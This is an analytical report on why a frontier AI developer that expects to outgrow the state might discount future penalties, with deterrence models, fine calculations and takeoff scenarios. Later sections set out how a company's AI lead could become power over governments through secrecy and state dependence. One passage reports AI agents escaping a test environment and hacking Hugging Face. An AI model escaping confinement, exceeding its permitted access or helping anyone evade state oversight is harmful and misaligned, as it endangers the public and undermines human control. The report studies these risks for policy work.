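# Why an AI developer that expects to outgrow the state might discount future regulation

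## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A company that expects a law, and expects someone to enforce it, often changes its conduct before the law exists. Policymakers rely on this effect in AI because many of the rules they propose for frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI systems) are not yet in force. But the effect may be weak for a developer that expects AI to improve so fast that its own systems will soon make it more powerful than any regulator. A fine that might come in three years gives such a developer little reason for caution today, because it doubts that anyone will be able to collect it.

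The argument is about incentives, so it can hold even if the developer is wrong about the future. It applies only to developers that really expect to outgrow the state.

### How a rule restrains a company before it exists

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a new model for dangerous abilities before its own staff use it. No law requires the test, but the developer may run it anyway. If the model causes harm, a court may later make the developer pay. An accident would also give legislators a reason to write a harsher law. And if a later law requires testing, a developer that skipped it may have to withdraw the model and rebuild whatever depends on it, which could cost far more than testing at the start. The developer would face these consequences only in the future, and only if the state is able to impose them then.

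*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) presents an economic model of how polluting firms try to head off stricter laws. The model is a game with three stages. First, the firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the cuts and decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter law. Finally, the firms produce and sell. If the firms cut enough in the first stage, a campaign is no longer worth the cost to consumers, and no law follows.

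The same economists tested the idea on American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation was forcing reductions. They used conservation group membership to measure how likely regulation was in each state, and found lower releases where membership was higher, after correcting for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join. This measure is indirect because a strong conservation group can also embarrass a firm in the local press, so the data cannot fully separate fear of legislation from fear of bad publicity.

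In one limiting case of the model, organising costs consumers so much that they will never campaign, so the firms face no threat and voluntary cuts are an unnecessary expense. A developer that expects to outgrow the state would see its own precautions in much the same way, but for a different reason. It would expect that even if citizens campaigned for a law and won, the law would go unenforced.

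Voluntary restraint seems to reduce the demand for law. In the experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, relatively modest environmental programmes by firms dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules, most strongly when every company in an industry joined. But getting every company to join is hard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, points out that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry while its competitors bear most of the cost. So some developers will cut corners even where nobody doubts the state's authority.

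*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, concludes that the prospect of regulatory scrutiny often leads AI companies to formalise their practices. It also warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts review boards and documents that satisfy a regulator but otherwise carries on much as before.

Companies also restrain themselves for reasons other than the law. Meyer (2012), in *Political contestation in the shadow of hierarchy*, studied how industry set standards for intermodal transport, which moves freight between different kinds of vehicle. Self-regulation there did not depend on a credible threat of government intervention, and such a threat could even harm it by drawing the process into political dispute. A developer that no longer feared regulators might therefore still be careful, and the argument covers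 only the part of its care that comes from fear of the state.

### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. In this report, a fast takeoff lasts months or less and a slow one lasts years. The difference between days and months doesn't matter here because a legislature or a court can do little in a few months.

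The usual explanation of why a takeoff might be fast is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up the research further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start this loop, but are probably getting close.

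"Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for a level of technological and other advantages that would allow "complete world domination". Less dramatically, it is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all opposition, including states. Earlier writers had used the idea without defining it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the term to whichever actor controls the decisive AI system, whether a state or a company.

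A developer could escape punishment with less than that. It only has to withstand the governments that could punish it, above all the government of the country where it has its offices and data centres. A lead over rivals is not enough, because a company with by far the best model in the world may still have to pay its fines.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

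1. Takeoff will be fast.
2. This developer will lead it.
3. The lead will become power over states, and not only over rival developers.
4. That will happen before any state imposes and collects the penalties for what the developer does now.
5. So future penalties carry little weight in what the developer decides today.

The first four statements are predictions, and evidence could overturn any of them.

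The argument rests partly on speed. As a field matures, each further advance tends to need more work, so an intelligence explosion requires the automated workforce to grow faster than the problems get harder. Economists measure this balance with *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and calculate that at such values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and the models simplified. A solid finding that *r* is below 1 would remove the main reason to expect a fast takeoff from software alone, as would a finding that experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. Even on the central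 estimates, a year and a half is long enough for a determined government to act.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) raises a different objection. In its simplest scenario, the remaining problems are so easy that even an agent acting at random soon finds something useful, and greater intelligence speeds up progress only 1.8 times. Intelligence gives a large speed-up only where there are many uncertain hypotheses to sort through, and in the physical world testing those hypotheses takes slow experiments. The objection is weaker for AI research, most of which happens on computers, than for the later stage at which a developer would have to turn clever software into weapons or factories.

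The argument also assumes that a single developer gains a lead, which would not happen if rivals kept level throughout a takeoff. According to Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Only one company can end up clearly in front, so if all three expect to, at least two are wrong. Today's close race does not rule out a clear lead later, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that when growth is super-exponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone is on the same path.

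The step from beating rivals to overpowering a state is the most contentious. A company might do this through, for example, cyberweapons, new military technology or a government's dependence on its AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that AI companies could develop capabilities that rival or exceed those of states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to build superintelligent AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. But in most versions of that doctrine, the winner is a superpower. If a government controls the company's systems, the company's success strengthens the government, and this developer is counting on the opposite. The same paper also describes a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone a military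 technology that beats all others.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a blunter objection in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious consequences. In his example, a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. His point about confiscation holds up better than his budget figure, which is now far too low, since frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. He granted that a very fast jump in capability, especially an unexpected one, could bring a decisive strategic advantage. Evidence that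 governments will have systems as good as the developer's, or will take control of the developer in time, would undermine this step.

Even if the rest of the argument is true, it fails if states can enforce their rules faster than AI advances. A developer that will be beyond the state's reach in four years still has to take seriously any rule that can be enforced against it next year. A fine that follows an investigation, a trial and two appeals may come too late, but an order to switch off a model can take effect the same day.

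The argument doesn't require a developer to be certain that it will outgrow the state. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that a state will impose and collect it. Suppose a developer gives a fast takeoff a 70 percent chance, and gives each of the three later predictions a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones come true. The probability that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. If the developer can escape the penalty only this way, the expected penalty is still about three quarters of the full amount. At 90 percent for each prediction, the probability that all four hold is about 66 percent, and the expected penalty falls to about one third. The argument is therefore strongest for developers that are confident at every step.

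The conclusion also assumes that the developer weighs costs and benefits, which not every developer does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a hypothetical idealistic founder who is content to run at a loss, is sure that the problem of aligning superhuman AI with human values is solved, and releases the system against all warnings. Penalties would also fail to deter this founder, but not because the state is weak. If companies that expect to outgrow the state still spent heavily to prepare for its future rules, that would cast doubt on the argument's final step, even if the first four were correct.

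### Doubting the state's will and doubting its capacity

A company can disbelieve a threat of regulation because it thinks the government is unwilling or unable to act. British press regulation is a clear case of unwillingness. The LSE Media Policy Project's *Credible Threats* argues that the threat of a press law "always sounds hollow" because of a loose consensus in favour of press freedom. Nobody supposed that newspapers could resist the police or the courts, but editors had reason to think that ministers would rather not use them.

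Many reasons for doubting AI regulation concern governments' reluctance to act. Legislators may fear losing a race with another country, or may listen to lobbyists. A developer that relies on this reluctance is taking a risk, because one serious accident or election can change it. The argument here concerns governments' ability to regulate instead. The developer expects that even a government determined to punish it, with public support, would fail.

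Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further AI development posed unacceptable risks. Barnett lists ways they could lose this ability, most of which concern capacity. For example, governments could lose track of AI chips, or research could make it possible to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. A separate group concerns political feasibility. Barnett rates company influence on politics as reversible, but the development of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse.

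In Barnett's account, governments could lose control without any company becoming powerful. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, the state would struggle to find everyone who was training one, but it could still fine or imprison the people it found. In this argument, by contrast, the state knows where the developer is and what it is doing, but the developer expects that by the time the penalty comes due, the state will be unable to make it comply.

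### Why a mistaken belief weakens deterrence too

Deterrence depends on what a company expects. The threat of punishment does not deter a developer that is convinced no state will be able to punish it, even if the developer is wrong. If takeoff turns out to be slow and the state keeps all its authority, the developer will pay its fine in full, but only after it has made the reckless decision and perhaps after the harm has occurred. Conversely, a developer that is about to outgrow the state but does not realise it will still fear regulators.

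Evidence about how fast AI will advance cannot show what developers believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, observes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. A company's expectation is in practice that of the few people who make its decisions, and they may disagree with each other.

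Two questions of fact remain. The first is how common the belief is among the people who run frontier developers, and how firmly they hold it. If hardly any of them hold it, the argument may be valid but describe no actual company. The second is whether governments can change the belief by giving developers convincing evidence that states will still be able to enforce their rules when the penalties fall due.

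## How the expectation changes the weight of a penalty

A developer that doubts the state's power to collect future penalties can calculate how much to discount them. If its doubts are moderate, the discount is fairly small. A large enough reward for moving fast can weaken deterrence much more than such doubts do.

### Deterrence as a calculation

Economists usually treat breaking a rule like any other decision under uncertainty. The classic account is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. In this account, people commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Their costs and benefits differ from other people's, but their motives need not. Becker meant the account to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery and murder, so it extends to companies.

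Let *Y* be the gain from the offence, *f* the punishment in money terms and *p* the probability of conviction. The expected value of offending is

*p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*)

where U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, whom economists call risk neutral, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment then makes no difference. If offenders dislike risk, a harsher punishment deters them more than an equal percentage rise in the probability. If they enjoy risk, the probability matters more.

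People with experience of the courts often say that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker inferred from this that offenders tend to like risk, at least at the punishments they face. Statistical estimates for seven serious crimes, including burglary and car theft, were consistent with this, but they are a weak guide to how a technology company would behave.

Becker's model also implies that, if offenders are risk neutral, society can save money by catching very few of them and imposing enormous fines on those few. This is because catching offenders is expensive, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. An AI regulator following this approach would employ a handful of inspectors and threaten ruinous fines. But raising a fine beyond what the company can pay adds no further deterrence.

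### Offenders who cannot pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it could not pay in full for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they can lose.

In Shavell's model, a party chooses an amount *x* to spend on care. The probability of an accident is then *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm *L*. The best *x* for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, but a risk-neutral party with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Suppose a $10m precaution would cut the chance of a $5bn accident by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $50m to society but only about $5m to a company with $500m in assets, so the company does not take it.

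Such a party may also take on activities that it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The party will also be reluctant to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay for. This is one reason to make insurance compulsory, and Shavell (2005) later examined rules that require parties to hold enough assets or liability insurance before they begin an activity.

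Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* applies the same reasoning to AI. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the accident could be.

A developer that expects to outgrow the state is in a similar position for the opposite reason. It would have plenty of money, but nobody could make it pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, separate these two problems, which economists had often treated as one. They call a party that may never have to answer in court a "disappearing defendant". Its expected liability falls in proportion to its chance of escaping, whereas a judgment-proof party's liability is capped at what it can pay.

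The difference between being unable to pay and expecting to escape punishment matters most for precautions that make accidents smaller rather than rarer. Suppose a precaution would reduce the harm from an accident from $50bn to $40bn. A company with $10bn loses everything in either case, so the precaution is worth nothing to it. A company with ample funds and a 50 percent chance of escaping punishment would save $5bn in expected liability if the accident happened, so it keeps half its original incentive. A company short of funds can even spend too much on care, because victims can no longer claim the money it spends.

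The liability rule matters too. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that the negligence rule works better on judgment-proof parties, since they can avoid liability by meeting the standard. But courts also ask whether the accident would have happened even with proper care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan found that with this test included, the negligence rule works no better than strict liability on a defendant that may disappear.

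### Adding the chance of escape

For a developer that may outgrow the state, the expected penalty is

(1 − *q*) × *p* × *F*

*F* is the size of the penalty, and *p* is the chance that the state catches and punishes the developer if the state keeps its authority. *q* is the developer's estimate of the chance that no state can enforce the penalty when it falls due.

Suppose that skipping a safety step would save a developer $0.5bn. The penalty is $10bn, and the developer puts *p* at 0.2.

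| *q* | Expected penalty | Net result of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.0bn | −$1.5bn |
| 0.1 | $1.8bn | −$1.3bn |
| 0.5 | $1.0bn | −$0.5bn |
| 0.75 | $0.5bn | 0 |
| 0.9 | $0.2bn | +$0.3bn |

The expected penalty falls in proportion to the chance of escape, so a developer that sees a 10 percent chance of escape still faces 90 percent of the deterrent. Skipping the step saves money only if *q* is above 0.75. A developer that gave each of the argument's four predictions a 90 percent chance would put *q* at about 0.66. Its expected penalty would be about $0.69bn, so it should still take the step. It would need roughly 93 percent confidence in every prediction for skipping to save money.

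The *q* needed to change the decision depends on how close the decision was to begin with. If skipping the step saved $1.9bn instead of $0.5bn, a *q* of just over 0.05 would be enough. Modest doubts about the state's future would therefore change few decisions about cheap precautions, but could change many about expensive ones, such as holding back a finished model for several months.

A legislator could try to make up for *q* by raising the fine. Doubling it cancels a *q* of 0.5, and a *q* of 0.9 requires a tenfold increase, to $100bn. This assumes the developer is risk-neutral. If its leaders enjoy risk, the fine would have to rise by more. In practice, the company also can't pay more than everything it owns.

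### Adding the prize

In the example so far, a developer that skips the step gains only the money it would have spent, but a developer in a race may also gain time. Suppose the time saved raises its chance of winning an advantage worth $1tn by 0.2 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.002 × $1tn, or $2bn.

The expected penalty also falls slightly, because in this example a developer that wins the advantage is beyond punishment. If *q* was 0.1 before, it is now 0.102, and the expected penalty falls from $1.8bn to $1.796bn. The net result of skipping the step is

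$2bn + $0.5bn − $1.796bn = +$0.704bn

Without the prize, the same developer would have expected to lose $1.3bn by skipping.

Nearly all of this change comes from the prize. Even if the developer saw no chance of escape beyond the extra 0.2 percentage points, skipping would still gain it about $0.5bn. For a developer that otherwise trusted the state completely, skipping becomes worthwhile once it raises the chance of winning by about 0.15 percentage points. Doubting the state's authority lowers that threshold only slightly, to about 0.13 points at a *q* of 0.1.

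A $1tn commercial lead over rivals would tempt a developer to be careless just as much as equally valuable power over a state, even if the developer fully expected to pay its fines. Carelessness by a leading developer is therefore poor evidence that it expects to outgrow the government.

A large enough fine could in principle outweigh the prize, but the fine needed rises steeply as *q* increases. The smallest fine that would deter the developer is about $14bn at a *q* of 0.1, $25bn at 0.5 and almost $130bn at 0.9.

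The result in this example depends heavily on how much skipping the step improves the developer's odds of winning the prize, which nobody can measure. An error of a tenth of a percentage point changes the result by $1bn, and a developer that wants to go ahead can easily persuade itself of the higher figure. Skipping the step could also put the developer's own future at risk. If it added 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an accident that destroyed $1tn of the company's value, the $2bn gain would disappear and skipping would again lose about $1.3bn. So the prize weakens deterrence only if the developer thinks skipping the step improves its chances of winning by more than the added risk of an accident reduces them.

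*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, where the damage grows with the technology's power and some industries cannot switch back. If the potential damage is large, society should usually adopt the technology more slowly when it is improving faster. Private firms can adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A developer that expects to escape penalties expects to bear even less of it, and is most likely to expect this when the technology is improving fastest.

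### How long enforcement takes

The chance of escape depends on when the penalty falls due. Suppose a developer sees a constant yearly chance *h* of passing beyond enforcement, and the penalty falls due *T* years after the offence. Then

*q* = 1 − e^(−*hT*)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Because *h* is a continuous rate, 20 percent a year gives a *q* of 18 percent after one year. With the same $10bn penalty and the same *p* as before, the results are:

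| Yearly chance *h* | Delay *T* | *q* | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 year | 5% | $1.90bn |
| 5% | 5 years | 22% | $1.56bn |
| 20% | 1 year | 18% | $1.64bn |
| 20% | 5 years | 63% | $0.74bn |

At 20 percent a year, shortening a case from five years to one more than doubles the expected penalty. To get the same effect without shortening the case, the state would have to raise the fine from $10bn to about $22bn. Fast enforcement can therefore restore much of the deterrence that the developer's expectation removes, even if the expectation does not change. This counts against Becker's proposal of rare but enormous fines, since a company has more reason to appeal a very large fine and each appeal adds to the delay.

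Delay weakens penalties for ordinary companies too. A firm that discounts future payments at 10 percent a year takes nearly 40 percent off a fine due in five years. Adding *h* has the same effect as raising that rate, so an outsider who sees a company disregard a distant fine can't tell whether ordinary discounting or *h* is the reason.

A developer that expects a fast takeoff is also unlikely to believe that its chance of outgrowing the state is the same every year. It would probably expect its position to change little for some time and then a great deal within months. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance of a takeoff three years from now that would put it beyond the state's reach. It would then discount a penalty due in four years by 60 percent, but would not discount one due in two years. Shortening a case from five years to four would therefore not strengthen the deterrent, while shortening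 it from four years to two would fully restore it.

This makes the timing of penalties hard to plan, because a regulator doesn't know the date that the developer has in mind. The safest course is to make some penalties fall due very early. (A state may also act before any offence has occurred, a separate option with its own risks.)

### Unenforceable, late or worthless

A penalty can lose its weight because the state cannot enforce it, because the penalty comes too late, or because the developer no longer cares about money. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

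A penalty can become unenforceable because the developer is powerful enough to disobey a judgment. Weil points out that the harm itself could also make a penalty unenforceable. Nobody could bring a lawsuit over human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still leave the courts unable to function, in which case quicker trials would not help.

A penalty comes too late if the state could have enforced it soon after the offence but not by the end of the case. Faster enforcement does help here, as does attaching penalties to earlier events. Weil proposes punitive damages (damages beyond the victims' losses) for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and for the much larger catastrophe that the same behaviour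 could have caused. Weil is concerned with disasters too big to insure, but his proposal would also impose the penalty earlier, while the courts still work and can still reach the developer.

The proposal depends on near misses being common. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to give developers enough reason to reduce the most extreme risks. A fast takeoff might leave little time for near misses to occur.

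Compulsory insurance could also bring costs forward, because a company pays premiums before any accident. An insurer that expected courts to go on enforcing judgments would charge for the full risk, whatever the developer believed about its own power. But according to Shavell's analysis, insurance encourages care only where the insurer can observe it and charge careless customers more. Otherwise, a company with full cover may become less careful. Judging whether a developer has tested a model well enough is much harder than checking whether a factory has sprinklers.

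Requiring a developer to deposit money in advance ensures that it can pay a penalty. But its incentive to comply comes from the difference between getting the deposit back and losing it. If a court will decide in five years whether to return the deposit, and the developer expects to be able to take the money back by then regardless of the ruling, the deposit has the same weakness as a fine.

A fine could also matter less to a developer after a takeoff, even if the state keeps full authority and collects every dollar. If the developer is a hundred times richer by then, a $10bn fine takes the same share of its wealth as $100m would have taken before. Or the developer may by then care about computing power or political influence and hardly at all about cash, in which case raising the fine does little good. Before a takeoff, a fine could hurt more than its size suggests, because a developer racing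 to buy chips has an urgent use for every dollar.

Non-financial sanctions still deter a developer when fines do not. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate offence for serious harm by an AI system. The company would avoid conviction only if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or hold back a capability, or could place it on probation with a supervised compliance programme. Slabe also mentions Australian workplace laws under which company officers face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death. An executive who expects to be extremely rich would still want to avoid prison. But all of these sanctions require a state that can enforce its orders, so they do not change *q*.

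### The fines now in law

The $10bn fine in these examples is far larger than the maximum fines for AI developers in American state law. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, allows penalties of up to $1m per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10m, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

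A large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1m for a first violation of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and $3m for each later one (New York State Senate). Violations include failing to report a serious incident or to follow the company's own published safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the earlier limits as $10m and $30m. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

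The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines because it ties them to revenue. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* gives the limit for practices that the Act bans as 7 percent or €35m.

The table applies these limits to a hypothetical developer with $50bn in annual turnover, with *p* again at 0.2. Skipping the safety step in the first example saved $500m.

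| Law | Maximum fine | Expected penalty at *q* = 0 | Expected penalty at *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, per violation | $1m | $0.2m | $0.1m |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | $0.2m | $0.1m |
| New York RAISE Act, each later violation | $3m | $0.6m | $0.3m |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.5bn | $300m | $150m |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | $3.5bn | $700m | $350m |

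The American state fines are too small to affect a decision worth $500m, whatever the developer believes about the future, and even the old $10m limits would have been too small. The European fine for general-purpose models is also too small unless the developer thinks the chance of punishment is above one in three. At these odds, only the fine for banned practices is large enough for *q* to change the decision, with the threshold at about 0.29.

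EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's implied value at about $1.5tn and OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation at $1.25tn. A $1m fine is to Anthropic roughly what seven cents is to a person with $100,000. But even a trillion-dollar developer could be judgment proof, because a valuation is not cash. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* reports that Anthropic has nearly $901bn in infrastructure commitments, and a company's shares would lose much of their value after a catastrophe.

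Fines tied to revenue keep up with a growing company better than fixed sums do, but they still lag. The European limit depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. If a developer's revenue grew tenfold in a year, a fine of 3 percent of the earlier figure would be 0.3 percent of the new one. The procedure also takes time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

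The chance of punishment may also be low for reasons unrelated to takeoff. Slabe reports that in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. According to a legal analysis Slabe cites, none of the new state AI laws clearly required anyone to report the incident. OpenAI's expected penalty under those laws was close to zero, even though the government had lost none of its power.

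A small fine may still be enough to make a developer publish a safety framework or report an incident, because doing so costs very little. Reports help the authorities discover more serious offences, which raises *p*, and discover them sooner, which shortens *T*. The RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also leaves other legal remedies in place, so a developer that harms people may owe far more than the Act's maximum penalty.

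A finding against a company can also cost it more than the fine. Investors in Anthropic's share offering were already worried about regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). If a violation lowered a $1.5tn valuation by 0.1 percent, shareholders would lose $1.5bn, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine. The loss would come within days, long before most developers could expect to outgrow the state. But investors who shared the developer's expectations might see no reason to sell.

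## How a technical lead could become power over a state

To put a number on *q*, the chance that no state can enforce a penalty against it, a developer needs some account of how it would get out of reach. Its government can search its offices, arrest its staff and freeze its bank accounts. The usual account has four links:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so a lead of a few months over rivals becomes a very large gap in capability.
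2. The leader keeps its best systems to itself.
3. The state comes to depend on the leader's systems, or falls behind them.
4. The state tries to enforce its rules and fails.

Cotra outlines this chain for a single leading company. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask more broadly how a small group, such as company executives, generals, or a head of government and their allies, could use AI to seize power. All four writers treat the outcome as a danger to prevent.

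### How a gap of months grows

Once AI greatly accelerates AI research, a three-month lead over rivals will amount to far more progress than it does today. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead around the time AI matches human researchers would quickly develop systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

A simple model gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose the pace of research grows at a constant rate and reaches ten times today's after 18 months, in line with the tenfold rise that Chan and colleagues calculated. A rival follows the same path *L* months behind. When the leader reaches the tenfold pace, its advantage, counted in months of progress at today's pace, is

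(10 / *k*) × (1 − e^(−*kL*))

where *k* is the monthly growth rate, about 0.128.

| Lead on the calendar | Gap at today's pace | Gap when the leader's research runs ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 25 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 42 months |

Without a large acceleration, most of this effect disappears. If AI only doubled the pace of research, a three-month lead would equal at most six months of progress at today's pace. In ECPS's *Tom Davidson*, an interview for a research centre on populism, Davidson, who has worked on these dangers for years, gives an intelligence explosion within the next five years a chance of around 50 percent, so he thinks the chain may well not start in that time.

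The lead also stays three months long. Three months from now, the rival will have what the leader has today. If research is still accelerating, the leader will have moved further ahead by then. But if progress runs into a limit, the rival will reach the same limit three months after the leader. Anything the leader wants to build in the physical world while its advantage is greatest, such as a factory, has to be built within those three months.

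Copying could shorten the lead. Researchers change employers, spies steal files, and competitors can train their own models on a public model's answers. If copying cut the lead from three months to one and a half, the modeled gap would fall from 25 months to 14. Secrecy can lengthen the lead, since a company that publishes nothing can still read what its rivals publish.

The model also assumes that both companies have enough computing power to follow the same path. If AI makes ideas easy to generate, the number of experiments a company can run will limit its progress, and every large experiment needs chips. A rival with more chips could then overtake a leader with better ideas, and a government that controls who may buy chips would influence which company leads.

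### The older dispute over slow takeoff

Long before AI agents did any research, researchers argued about whether one project could gain a large lead over the rest of the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano made the best-known case for expecting a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected this mainly because someone will probably build a slightly worse but still very useful AI before anyone builds one that can transform the economy. Many companies will want to build and sell the weaker version, so growth will already have sped up by the time the stronger one arrives. By then, rivals, armies and police forces would have systems almost as good as the best.

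Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this picture for the sake of argument but drew the opposite conclusion. Christiano had compared the coming change to the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo reasoned that a technological lead of roughly thirty years could have been enough to defeat everyone else in the industrial era. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years. Leads of that length are common among technology projects today, so a slow takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage.

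He later wrote that an important part of the argument was flawed. One clear weakness is that if invention speeds up 10 to 100 times, spying, hiring and copying may speed up too, which would shorten leads along with the time it takes to win a war. The four-month figure is alarming only if companies can still keep a lead that long under those conditions.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano and Kokotajlo agreed more about countries than about companies. Christiano accepted that a country far enough ahead could win a war easily, and that it would need less and less time to get that far ahead as progress accelerated. But he argued that for a company with a small share of the world's computing power to do the same, its size would have to give it an enormous advantage that the rest of the market had somehow failed to exploit. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was significantly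 more likely if a nation-state was involved.

The leading American companies have since stayed within months of each other, which supports Christiano on one point. But this is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because both men were arguing about what would happen once AI itself was driving growth. A developer estimating its own *q* can learn more from the two sides' agreement that a private company was the less likely winner.

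### Keeping the best systems inside the company

A technical lead helps a company resist its government only if the government lacks the same systems. Cotra suggests that the leading company might use its most advanced AI only internally. With exclusive use of a huge superintelligent workforce, it could plausibly develop weapons that would threaten even the American military.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also treat exclusive access as one of the main conditions for a coup. A few people could direct an AI workforce at military research, strategy or hacking while everyone else still had much weaker systems. Secrecy would also help them, because officials cannot prepare for a capability they have never seen.

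Keeping its best model secret is hard for a frontier developer because it has to pay for chips and data centres, and it raises much of the money by selling access to its models or by persuading investors that it soon will. Anthropic's commitments of nearly $901bn would be difficult to meet without customers. A developer could sell its second-best model instead, as long as that model was good enough to attract buyers. A rival could then win those buyers by releasing a better one, so secrecy loses a developer more revenue in a close race than when it is far ahead.

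Secrets are also hard to keep in a large company. Hundreds of employees may know roughly what a new system can do, and some of them would object to a plan against their own government. But as AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this change in particular, because colleagues who can refuse to cooperate have long protected against abuse of power.

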